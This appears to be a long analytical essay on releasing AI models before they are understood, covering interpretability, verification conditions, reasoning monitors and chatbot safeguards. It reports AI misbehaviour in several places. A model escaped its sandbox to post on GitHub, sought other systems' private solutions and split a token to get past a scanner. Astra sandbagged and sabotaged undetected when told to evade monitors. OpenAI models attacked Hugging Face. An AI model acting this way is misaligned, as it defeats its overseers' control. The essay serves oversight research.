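- Google DeepMind spent months tracing one task in its model Chinchilla. The components it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

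The compression argument is a strong case against expecting a full explanation of a model, but a release decision needs much less. It may only need to establish whether a model behaves differently when it detects no monitoring, and an inspector might do that without explaining how the model writes a sonnet. Hendrycks and Hiscott seem to agree. They favour representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons, and they report using it to make models more honest and harder to manipulate. This method still looks inside the model, but they reject the component-by-component approach. They suggest that Amodei's comparison with an MRI scan fits their method better, since an MRI shows active regions and cannot trace individual neurons.

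Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, answers the sceptics one by one in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). To the claim that models are too complex to understand, he replies that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists face a harder task and have not given up. Ho likewise points out that researchers can read every number in a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

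Complete access to a system helps people understand it but does not guarantee that they will. Jonas and Kording showed this in a 2017 paper on whether a neuroscientist could understand a microprocessor, every part of which can be measured.

Other sceptics tell Potts that analysis has produced no improvements. He replies that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to find a better classifier. He also says that close study of how models represent word order has helped today's models handle very long texts. Both are gains in performance, and Potts concedes that he has no success story yet on safety.

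His example is the sycophantic GPT-4o update. People noticed the fault in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. Ho stresses that OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that something was off, and he thinks that with good tools they might have traced that feeling to its cause. Both accounts can be right, but OpenAI already had a warning it could have acted on, so the case does not show that the release had to wait for a better understanding of the model.

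Potts also says that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on large, varied teams of people and AI systems trying to expose its weaknesses. He would also invest in interpretability for the time when those tests stop working. He expects that time to come because conditions will become more adversarial as models take on higher-stakes work.

Requiring a clean interpretability scan before release could also make the scan less reliable. Amodei says developers should treat interpretability like a hidden exam, being very reluctant to train a model on the results and not using them too often to guide changes in training. Astral Codex Ten explains that if training penalises a model for using a concept that helps it earn rewards, the model may come to represent the concept in another way that the scan does not detect.

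Repeated attempts raise the risk further. Suppose a scan has a 50% chance of missing a model's fault, and after each alarm the developer retrains the model, which alters its internals without removing the fault. If each scan's result is independent of the others, the model has an 87.5% chance of passing within three attempts (1 − 0.5³). Even with a scan that catches 95% of faults, the chance is 14%. A rule that required a clean scan would therefore also have to limit the number of attempts, or have someone outside the company run the final scan.

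### Licensing a surgeon

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison with surgeons to argue against the demand for understanding. Patients let surgeons operate on them although nobody can explain how a surgeon's brain reaches a decision. Surgeons earn a licence for a defined kind of work through exams and supervised practice, and they then work under the threat of lawsuits, discipline and loss of that licence.

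Konrad and colleagues accept that knowledge of a model's internals is useful evidence, but they consider it a fallacy to make it the deciding condition. They think such knowledge is unnecessary when people can check a model's outputs independently, and insufficient on its own because a fully transparent model could still be used for the wrong task, with nobody watching the results and no way to withdraw it.

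This builds on an older debate about how transparent algorithms should be. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argued that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and therefore ask too much of machines. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than humans in two kinds of situation.

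Konrad and colleagues' own evidence weakens the surgeon comparison. A hospital can infer a lot about a surgeon from an exam because long experience with people shows which skills tend to go together. AI skills are much more uneven. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants did better on many tasks with AI, but on one complex task beyond the system's abilities, those using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. Konrad and colleagues therefore propose authorising each use separately and never a model in general. That works for narrow products, but people use a general chatbot for almost anything.

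Surgeons also fail separately, while every user of a model is exposed to the same faults. If 1,000 surgeons each have a 1% chance of having some dangerous habit, on average 10 of them will have it, and the chance that 30 or more do is below one in a million. If one model with the same 1% chance did all their work, the average number of affected operating theatres would still be 10, but there would be a 1% chance that all 1,000 were affected and a 99% chance that none were. People who care most about avoiding disasters therefore have good reason to hold the model to a higher standard than any one surgeon.

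A shared fault is easier to notice, though. If the habit harms one patient in 1,000 and a surgeon operates 300 times a year, a single surgeon will have about one case every three years, but there will be nearly one a day across all 1,000 theatres. With good reporting, someone could spot the pattern within weeks and withdraw the model everywhere at once. The advantage disappears if nobody pools the reports, or if the harm takes years to show.

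Deception is the hardest case for the comparison. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a hidden aim, and that it is necessary where no other signal is reliable. But they deny that understanding a model brings control over it, citing Basu and colleagues' 53-point gap. That measure is too flawed to support their claim much.

Repairing a model is difficult. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features related to security risks in Mythos and found that the model became more aggressive, apparently because those features had been restraining it. But a release condition only requires developers to detect problems, since they can withhold a model if they find a hidden aim they can't remove.

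### Six conditions, and the weakest decides

In place of understanding, Konrad and colleagues propose Verification Coverage, a set of six conditions that a particular use of a model must meet. Each gets a 1 if it is in place and sufficiently documented, and a 0 if not. The result is the lowest of the six scores:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆).

One 0 is therefore enough to block the use. Take an invented clinic whose chatbot drafts answers to patients' questions about their prescriptions.

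| Condition | Arrangement at the clinic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage: real use stays within the approved purpose | 97% of logged questions are about prescriptions, and staff take over the rest | 1 |
| Verifier strength: someone or something can check the outputs | A pharmacist approves each answer before it goes out | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity: the clinic would detect failures and changes over time | Staff audit a random sample every week, large enough to reveal a rise in errors | 1 |
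| Accountability clarity: a named party is responsible | The chief pharmacist | 1 |
| Contestability: patients can get reasons and appeal | A doctor reviews complaints within two days, and the clinic records the outcomes | 1 |
| Revocation readiness: the clinic has set triggers for withdrawal | Staff can switch the chatbot off, but nobody has decided when they must | 0 |

The average score is 0.83, but the minimum is 0, so the clinic is not allowed to use the chatbot. The clinic could easily fix this by deciding, for example, that the chief pharmacist must switch the system off within an hour if it gives two harmful answers in a month. The clinic would then pass, even though nobody there knows how the model works.

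The same model would fail if the pharmacist stopped checking its answers. A general chatbot answering the same questions at home would also fail, because it has no approved purpose to stay within, nobody checks its answers before the patient reads them, and the developer seldom learns what happened to the patient. Konrad and colleagues would still allow a model to support decisions for which a named person is responsible, but not to act alone where the consequences are serious and no plausible check exists.

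Konrad and colleagues' scheme is therefore a demanding alternative to waiting for interpretability. They cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which the documents for only 62 included a prospective study of performance after release. The other 630 would all fail the scheme unless they have monitoring plans that those documents omit. Konrad and colleagues also rated the rules for five sectors, from medicine to criminal justice, and gave a low rating on at least one condition in every sector. Society licenses people without being able to inspect their reasoning directly, but under looser conditions than the scheme sets.

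The six conditions also rely on checks that a capable model might evade. Konrad and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish test transcripts from real ones nearly as well as people could, scoring 0.83 against their 0.92. They recommend using several independent evaluators, which would help more with honest mistakes than with a model that behaved well for all of them.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

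Many current models write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading a chain of thought requires no special tools, and a second model can scan millions of them for signs of trouble. Nanda considers this kind of monitoring an easier gain than interpretability. He argues that a model probably has to write down its intermediate steps on tasks at the limit of its ability, so it cannot easily leave out the important ones.

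Monitoring models' written reasoning has already proved useful. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, their written reasoning was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct events, according to a policy expert quoted in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026). But written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer. Chen and colleagues found that models often used a hint in a question without mentioning it in their reasoning. In mid-2025, OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

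GPT-6 Astra gave people reason to worry about releasing models before they are understood. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating and better at controlling what it wrote. Forkast, a trade publication, put its score for that control at 60.9%, up from 16.1%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

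OpenAI points out that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that it found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. It also judged Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

That comparison is harder to interpret if the flags depend partly on written reasoning, because a falling count is weaker evidence of improvement when the model is also getting harder to monitor. A monitor that catches 80% of 100 incidents raises 80 flags. If the count later falls to 40, there could have been 50 incidents at the same catch rate, or 100 incidents with the monitor catching only 40%. The monitors see what a model does as well as its reasoning, and the improvement may well be real.

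Astra's design may make its reasoning harder to monitor. A standard model passes each token once through all its layers, and whatever it writes becomes input for the next step. Part of Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a block of layers processes its own output several times before the model produces any text. Kahn reports studies in which such designs matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so other companies have a strong incentive to copy them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He still expects monitoring to become harder, for reasons unrelated to the design. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that other companies might go further, and called for an industry standard.

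Written reasoning can therefore replace inspection only while models write out their important steps and do not shape that writing for the reader. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought. This matters for OpenAI's proposal to make the first capability threshold depend on whether people can still monitor a model. Someone applying that rule would have to decide how much harder to monitor a model may become before it crosses the threshold.

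### Which models should wait?

A rule that no model be released until it is understood would be too strict. No developer could currently meet this rule for any large model, and it is unnecessary for many uses because users can check the output themselves. A programmer can run tests on code that a model wrote, and someone who asks for a draft invitation can judge whether it is good.

For high-stakes uses, Konrad and colleagues' conditions make a better rule, with inspection required where no other check would work. Because a pharmacist checks each answer, the clinic can use a model that nobody understands. But people ask general chatbots high-stakes questions whether or not anyone has approved that use. To cover these cases, a regulator would have to treat public access itself as a use and decide which of the six conditions the developer must meet.

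The case for waiting is strongest for models that can recognise tests, control what their reasoning reveals and do serious damage before anyone can step in. Tests of such a model's behaviour depend on its cooperation. Amodei used the phrase "basically unacceptable" about roughly this kind of system, Potts expects behavioural tests to stop working on such models, and Konrad and colleagues' concession about deception also applies to them. Astra already has some of these abilities, though OpenAI's tests also found it less inclined to misuse them than its predecessor was.

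"Understood" is too vague to serve as a release condition even for these models. A more practical condition would require evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. The method that produces this evidence would need a measured error rate on faults that were not deliberately inserted for testing. No interpretability tool has such a measurement yet, so applying the condition now would keep these models from the public for an unknown time, possibly years. A developer that is unwilling to accept this delay is relying on behavioural tests, safeguards and monitoring instead, and has to show that they are good enough.

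## Safeguards and when they are ready

Developers use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a 14-year-old tells ChatGPT that she wants to end her life and asks it to help her make a plan. Five safeguards could affect what happens next.

### One message, five layers

Age prediction decides which rules apply to the girl before she types anything. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and settings that it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. If she registered as an adult, she gets these protections only if OpenAI's software works out her age from signs such as her topics and hours of use. The child-safety organisation Common Sense Media tested this for its October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, using accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days its testers sent about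 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version.

Trained refusal is part of the model, which works from the whole conversation, so what the girl wrote earlier can affect its answer. But a refusal doesn't always last to the end of the reply. When a tester asked for a role-play in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT declined and then began the scene in the next sentence. Refusing is also not enough for this girl, who needs to be put in touch with someone who can help.

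Classifiers are separate programs that score text for signs of harm. An input classifier checks the user's message and an output classifier checks the model's reply, so they can block an answer even when the model does not refuse. Each checks only one side of the exchange, so it can miss harm that depends on both. For example, a reply containing a map of a school looks harmless without the earlier message in which the user talked about attacking one.

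Account-level review looks for patterns across many conversations, but it finds only what the company chooses to look for. In spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company must also decide what to do about the accounts it finds. According to Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026), OpenAI banned an account over violent activity in June 2025, eight months before the person linked to it killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had not told the police because, it said, nothing pointed to an imminent attack.

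ChatGPT's parental alerts reach only parents who have linked their account to their child's. An OpenAI employee reviews each flagged conversation first, and the company aims to notify the parent within an hour, its head of youth and families said in Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

Layered safeguards add little protection when they all fail for the same reason, and the same is true of repeated scans of a model. A teenager who registers as an adult loses both the teen rules and the parental alerts. If 10% of teenagers in crisis had done that and age prediction caught none of them, the alerts would miss at least that 10%, however well they worked for everyone else.

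### Moving the threshold

A classifier gives each message a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system refuses. In an invented example, 100 out of a million messages are harmful. The harmless messages score 0 on average and the harmful ones score 4, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Refuse at a score above | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
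|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2 | about 22,700 | 0.4% |
| 2.5 | 7 | about 6,200 | 1.5% |
| 3.0 | 16 | about 1,350 | 6% |
| 3.5 | 31 | about 230 | 23% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 stops 14 more harmful requests but adds more than 1,500 wrongful refusals for each one stopped. That might be justified for requests about biological weapons. For questions about medicines, it would drive away nurses and worried parents, some of them to chatbots with weaker safeguards. Only a better classifier can reduce one error without increasing the other. If a better classifier gave harmful messages an average score of 5, a threshold of 3 would miss 2 of them instead of 16, with no extra wrongful refusals.

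The right threshold also depends on what the safeguard does. An unneeded hotline number does little harm, although Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource on 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that did not call for one, and warned that teenagers may stop reading these resources. A parental alert can do harm even when it is accurate. In the same tests, a fictional suicidal 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father says the father would react violently if ChatGPT contacted him.

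### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

The strongest published results cover a narrow field, requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To detect these requests, Anthropic trains "constitutional classifiers" on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules about what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version.

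The safeguard works in two stages. First, a linear probe checks every exchange, which takes almost no extra computation because the probe uses activations the model has already computed. If it flags an exchange, another probe and a separate language model examine it, and the language model checks the answer together with the question. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than directly to a refusal.

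When Anthropic ran this system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The first version, from Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), led to 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The later version raises that cost by about 1%, according to a rough calculation from the two papers.

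Anthropic paid people to attack the system to find out what it misses. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets harmful answers to most questions in a field. After more than 1,700 hours, nobody had got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model does.

This result shows how much effort an attack takes, but it isn't a miss rate, and it depends on who is attacking. Paid attackers had also failed to find a fully successful method against an earlier two-stage design, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

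Comparisons between versions also rest on very few successful attacks. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on a system that checked questions and answers separately, and 2 in 226,000 attempts on one that checked them together. The second system's rate is less than half the first's, but if the two systems were equally weak, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the second about a quarter of the time.

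### Outside tests of consumer chatbots

Distress among users is much more common than interest in nerve agents, and harder to recognise. Common Sense Media wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis referral. Testers sent the prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

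| Replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to only about six prompts, too few to show that the new version was worse overall. Hotline referrals fell more sharply, by about 20 prompts, especially for depression, where they went from 63% to 3%. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not be the cause.

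A missing hotline may not be a fault. In October 2025 Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who had tested GPT-5 with Common Sense Media, praised it for giving advice suited to a user's condition instead of generically recommending a hotline. The count of responses that offer any resource avoids this problem because it includes referrals to a doctor or therapist. By that count, ChatGPT still failed to offer help in about 52 of 201 cases. Common Sense Media requires a 95% success rate for the most severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders.

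ChatGPT was much better at withholding harmful content. It generally gave no methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it refused every request for sexual role-play. The organisation still rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18.

ChatGPT's parental alerts did badly in a test by Common Sense Media, but the evidence is disputed. Testers spent up to an hour on each of more than a dozen new accounts, writing explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI said that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Accounts must be linked for about three hours before the controls are fully active, a requirement that OpenAI added to its help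 page only after seeing the draft report. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer.

In several weeks of broader testing, four alerts did arrive. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. That is plausible, but four alerts are little evidence for it.

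The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN had tested a different danger in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks and questioned ten chatbots in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and synagogue bombings. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots gave usable help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97% of responses. Claude discouraged violence most often, in 76% of responses. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused to help in more than half of their responses.

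Many of the questions would have been harmless on their own. ChatGPT failed to connect a request for a map of a high-school campus with the user's earlier interest in school violence, and supplied the map. Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, argues that Claude's results show the technology to prevent such harm exists and that other companies lack the will to use it. But the study's main scores reward refusal, so a chatbot that refused every question about schools would have scored perfectly. Google objected that CCDH had tested an older model and said the current one gives no information that can't be found in a library. Gizmodo found the study limited in scope and statistical rigour, but still alarming.

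Newer models still gave harmful replies in a campaign group's test from November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The group found that 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when testers made simple attempts to get round the safeguards. The article doesn't say how the group chose its prompts, so these percentages cannot be read as rates in ordinary use.

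### Why long conversations are harder

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before taking his life. ChatGPT at times suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company then acknowledged that its guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations.

Part of the problem is that small risks add up over a long conversation. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of a serious failure, a conversation with 100 replies has a 63% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the chance per reply is 2%, the chance for the conversation is 87%.

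There is good reason to expect the chance per reply to rise as a conversation gets longer. A model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it, which after hundreds of messages includes an established tone, claims that both the user and the model have affirmed, and earlier replies in which the model gave in to the user. Safety training and tests may also contain too few long conversations, because short ones are easier to write and grade. And a classifier that examines one exchange at a time may flag none of them, even when the conversation as a whole is becoming dangerous.

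Later tests found that chatbots handled explicit danger better but still had trouble with danger that developed gradually. Vasan judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o but said it could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), which covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, also found improvements on explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but judged the chatbots unsafe across the wider range of conditions.

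In the 2026 tests, ChatGPT did not directly help with suicide or self-harm, even in escalating conversations of up to an hour. This is encouraging, but some people in the cases Hill and Valentino-DeVries investigated had talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day over weeks. Other safeguards still worked poorly in long sessions. In one test, a teenager described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Across nearly 2,000 prompts, testers saw only two reminders to take a break, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. Three-hour sessions spread over several chats produced none, which suggests that the software tracks the length of each chat rather than the total time a teenager spends talking.

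### Which safeguards could have come first?

Several useful safeguards were available before OpenAI used them. A researcher described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI had not finished its own tests when it released the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Around 2020, Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tried the company's technology on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

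OpenAI could have hired psychiatrists to write and grade crisis prompts before it launched ChatGPT in 2022, as Common Sense Media later did without access to the model's internals. Parental controls didn't depend on a scientific discovery either, but OpenAI only added them in September 2025. It would have been reasonable to demand that these safeguards be in place before launch.

Other safeguards need data from real use. Setting a threshold well requires knowing how often innocent users trigger it, and Anthropic's figure of one in 2,000 came from real conversations. Age prediction relies on when and how people use their accounts. OpenAI needed a sample of real conversations in 2025, rather than invented test prompts, to learn that about 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

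Testing with real users does not require a full public release, however. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied emotional effects by recruiting 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. They expected the voice feature to matter and found that it did not, but the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but OpenAI did learn which users to watch. Once a company has one chatbot in use, it can also run a new classifier silently on existing traffic, as Anthropic did, before relying on it to protect users of the next model.

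### What "ready" could mean

A safeguard could count as ready when its developer has stated how often it misses, outsiders have checked that figure, and staff have rehearsed what to do when it fails.

Developers should report a safeguard's false-alarm rate along with its miss rate, since a system that refuses everything would have a miss rate of zero. To be 95% confident that a safeguard misses fewer than 5% of cases, a tester needs 59 representative cases without a miss, or about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. With 201 cases, a safeguard could miss at most four and still meet the 5% limit with that confidence, but ChatGPT missed about 52. Developers should also report separate rates for long conversations and new accounts, because a good average can hide a failure in either.

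The acceptable failure rate for a safeguard depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Missing one case in 20 would be fine for a homework reminder but intolerable for a safeguard against instructions that could kill thousands of people. Tom Siegel, who led Common Sense Media's tests, wants a 100% success rate for crisis referrals. No finite test can establish that rate, so in practice a developer has to choose a lower one and justify it.

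Outside testers need to know what a feature is supposed to do. If OpenAI had published the three-hour linking requirement earlier, Common Sense Media could have waited three hours, and the two would have disagreed about less. Testers also need access before release and some independence. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that tested ChatGPT for Teens. That funding evidently did not secure a favourable rating, but a developer should not be able to choose only sympathetic testers.

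Staff could easily rehearse a response plan by creating test accounts for invented teenagers and measuring how long it takes before a person reviews a flagged message and the parent hears about it. Common Sense Media reports that some mental health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a first explicit disclosure. OpenAI may need longer because ChatGPT has far more users, but it should know how much longer before it tells parents to rely on the alerts. Staff should also use the rehearsal to settle who decides whether to call the police, and what to do if the parent is the one endangering the teenager.

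These conditions are strictest when a company advertises a protection, because parents may then supervise their children less. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August 2026, but they did not work until 10 September. Oregon's attorney general accuses the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe for children when it knew otherwise (KLCC, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). OpenAI says it will keep building safeguards with experts. California will require crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance from July 2027, under a law that OpenAI endorsed.

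Holding back an unready safeguard can also leave people with a worse one. Teenagers were already using ChatGPT in August 2026, and postponing the teen version would have kept them on the old one, which named hotlines more often but encouraged them less often to involve an adult. Common Sense Media therefore asks OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. That would prevent failures like those in its tests, but its testers found age prediction so weak that many teenagers could register as adults and lose the protections that do work. It would be more workable to fix age prediction first and, in the meantime, advertise only the protections that have passed an outside test.

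## The argument for learning from use

OpenAI's main defence of early release is that some lessons come only from watching people use a model. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases a series of increasingly capable models, studies what happens, and applies the lessons to the next one. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman called the policy one of the company's best decisions and said it had become the industry standard.

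### Why OpenAI releases models early

OpenAI set out the policy in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and that developers should therefore gain experience with weaker systems and avoid situations where they have only one chance to get things right.

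OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, gives three reasons for the policy: the company learns about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people benefit from AI sooner. According to the post, the policy depends on progress being continuous. In that case, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI instead arrived in one sudden jump, developers would learn little about it from today's models.

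But lessons from one model do not always carry over to the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their isolated environment, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, it was told to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service. It spent an hour finding a way out of the isolated environment and also posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, because the benchmark's rules called for it.

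Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the March 2025 post for another reason. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it subtly biases the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI does say in the post that it may limit a model to trusted users or controlled settings if the risks become unacceptable, and it refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for severe risks. But it doesn't say how much evidence of a subtler harm, such as emotional dependence, would justify holding a model back.

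### Small steps and early benefits

In the 2023 statement, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI, adjust the economy and write rules. It has also said that first-hand experience brought more people into the debate about how society should adopt AI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) applies the idea to defence, arguing, for example, that as models get better at cyberattacks, people need to use them quickly to secure important software.

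This is a good argument for frequent releases, but not necessarily for early ones. Suppose a company's best model improves by one unit a month and the company releases a model every three months, so each release is three units better than the last. If the company tests every model for six months longer, the releases arrive later but are still three units apart. The public falls six months further behind the company's best model, which matters to anyone preparing defences. But the improvement between releases grows only if the company stops releasing models for a while and then resumes with a much better one.

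A small technical step can also have a large effect on people. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be fairly subtle, so it did not proactively announce it. It later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Users could hardly have adapted to the change without being told about it.

As for the benefits, OpenAI has argued that AI at about today's level "should diffuse everywhere". How much people lose by waiting for a release depends on what they can already use. Someone with no access to any model loses all the help one could have given them during the wait, while a ChatGPT user who waits a month for an update misses only a month of the update's improvements.

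Gains in capability can influence how far a company rolls back a model. When OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, it went back to the March version, although Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### What OpenAI learned from use

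After withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago". No test before release could have measured this habit, because it grew as people used the product.

Users also alerted OpenAI to a problem it was not looking for. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT knew them better than any human did and was revealing deep truths about the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails drew the company's attention to behaviour it had not seen before.

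The strongest recent example is the model that posted its results on GitHub. While a limited group inside OpenAI was using it, the company noticed several kinds of misbehaviour that its tests had missed. Once, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token (a kind of password), it split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them later. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on such incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions. When it then recreated a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

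This is good evidence that use reveals things that tests miss, but OpenAI learned all of it without a public release. Even limited use is not always contained. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already copied the model's method. OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face's systems in the same month that the company published this account.

### What the 0.07% figure means

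OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood. The analysis could not show whether ChatGPT had made these users ill.

The main problem with OpenAI's 0.07% figure is that it has no comparison group. People have psychotic and manic episodes whether or not they use chatbots. Suppose 1% of users have a condition that can cause such episodes, and 7% of those people show signs of one in their messages in a given week. OpenAI would then find signs in 0.07% of users even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health.

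Some of the signs may also be false alarms. OpenAI compares its search to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate. Suppose 0.03% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software detects 80% of them but also flags 0.046% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, about two thirds of them wrongly. The software could also miss people who never mention their delusions. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially.

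Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI took its sample after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, so the figure is weak evidence about what happened that spring.

ChatGPT could still be making some users worse. If the rate would have been 0.06% without it, the remaining 0.01% would amount to 80,000 of the 800 million people who used it each week at the time. Counting signs alone cannot show whether ChatGPT had this effect. The *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Such cases can show how a conversation might make someone worse, but not how often that happens.

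### The Replika warnings

People at OpenAI had worried about vulnerable users years before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company was supplying its technology to Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with their companions, according to Replika's former head of AI. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

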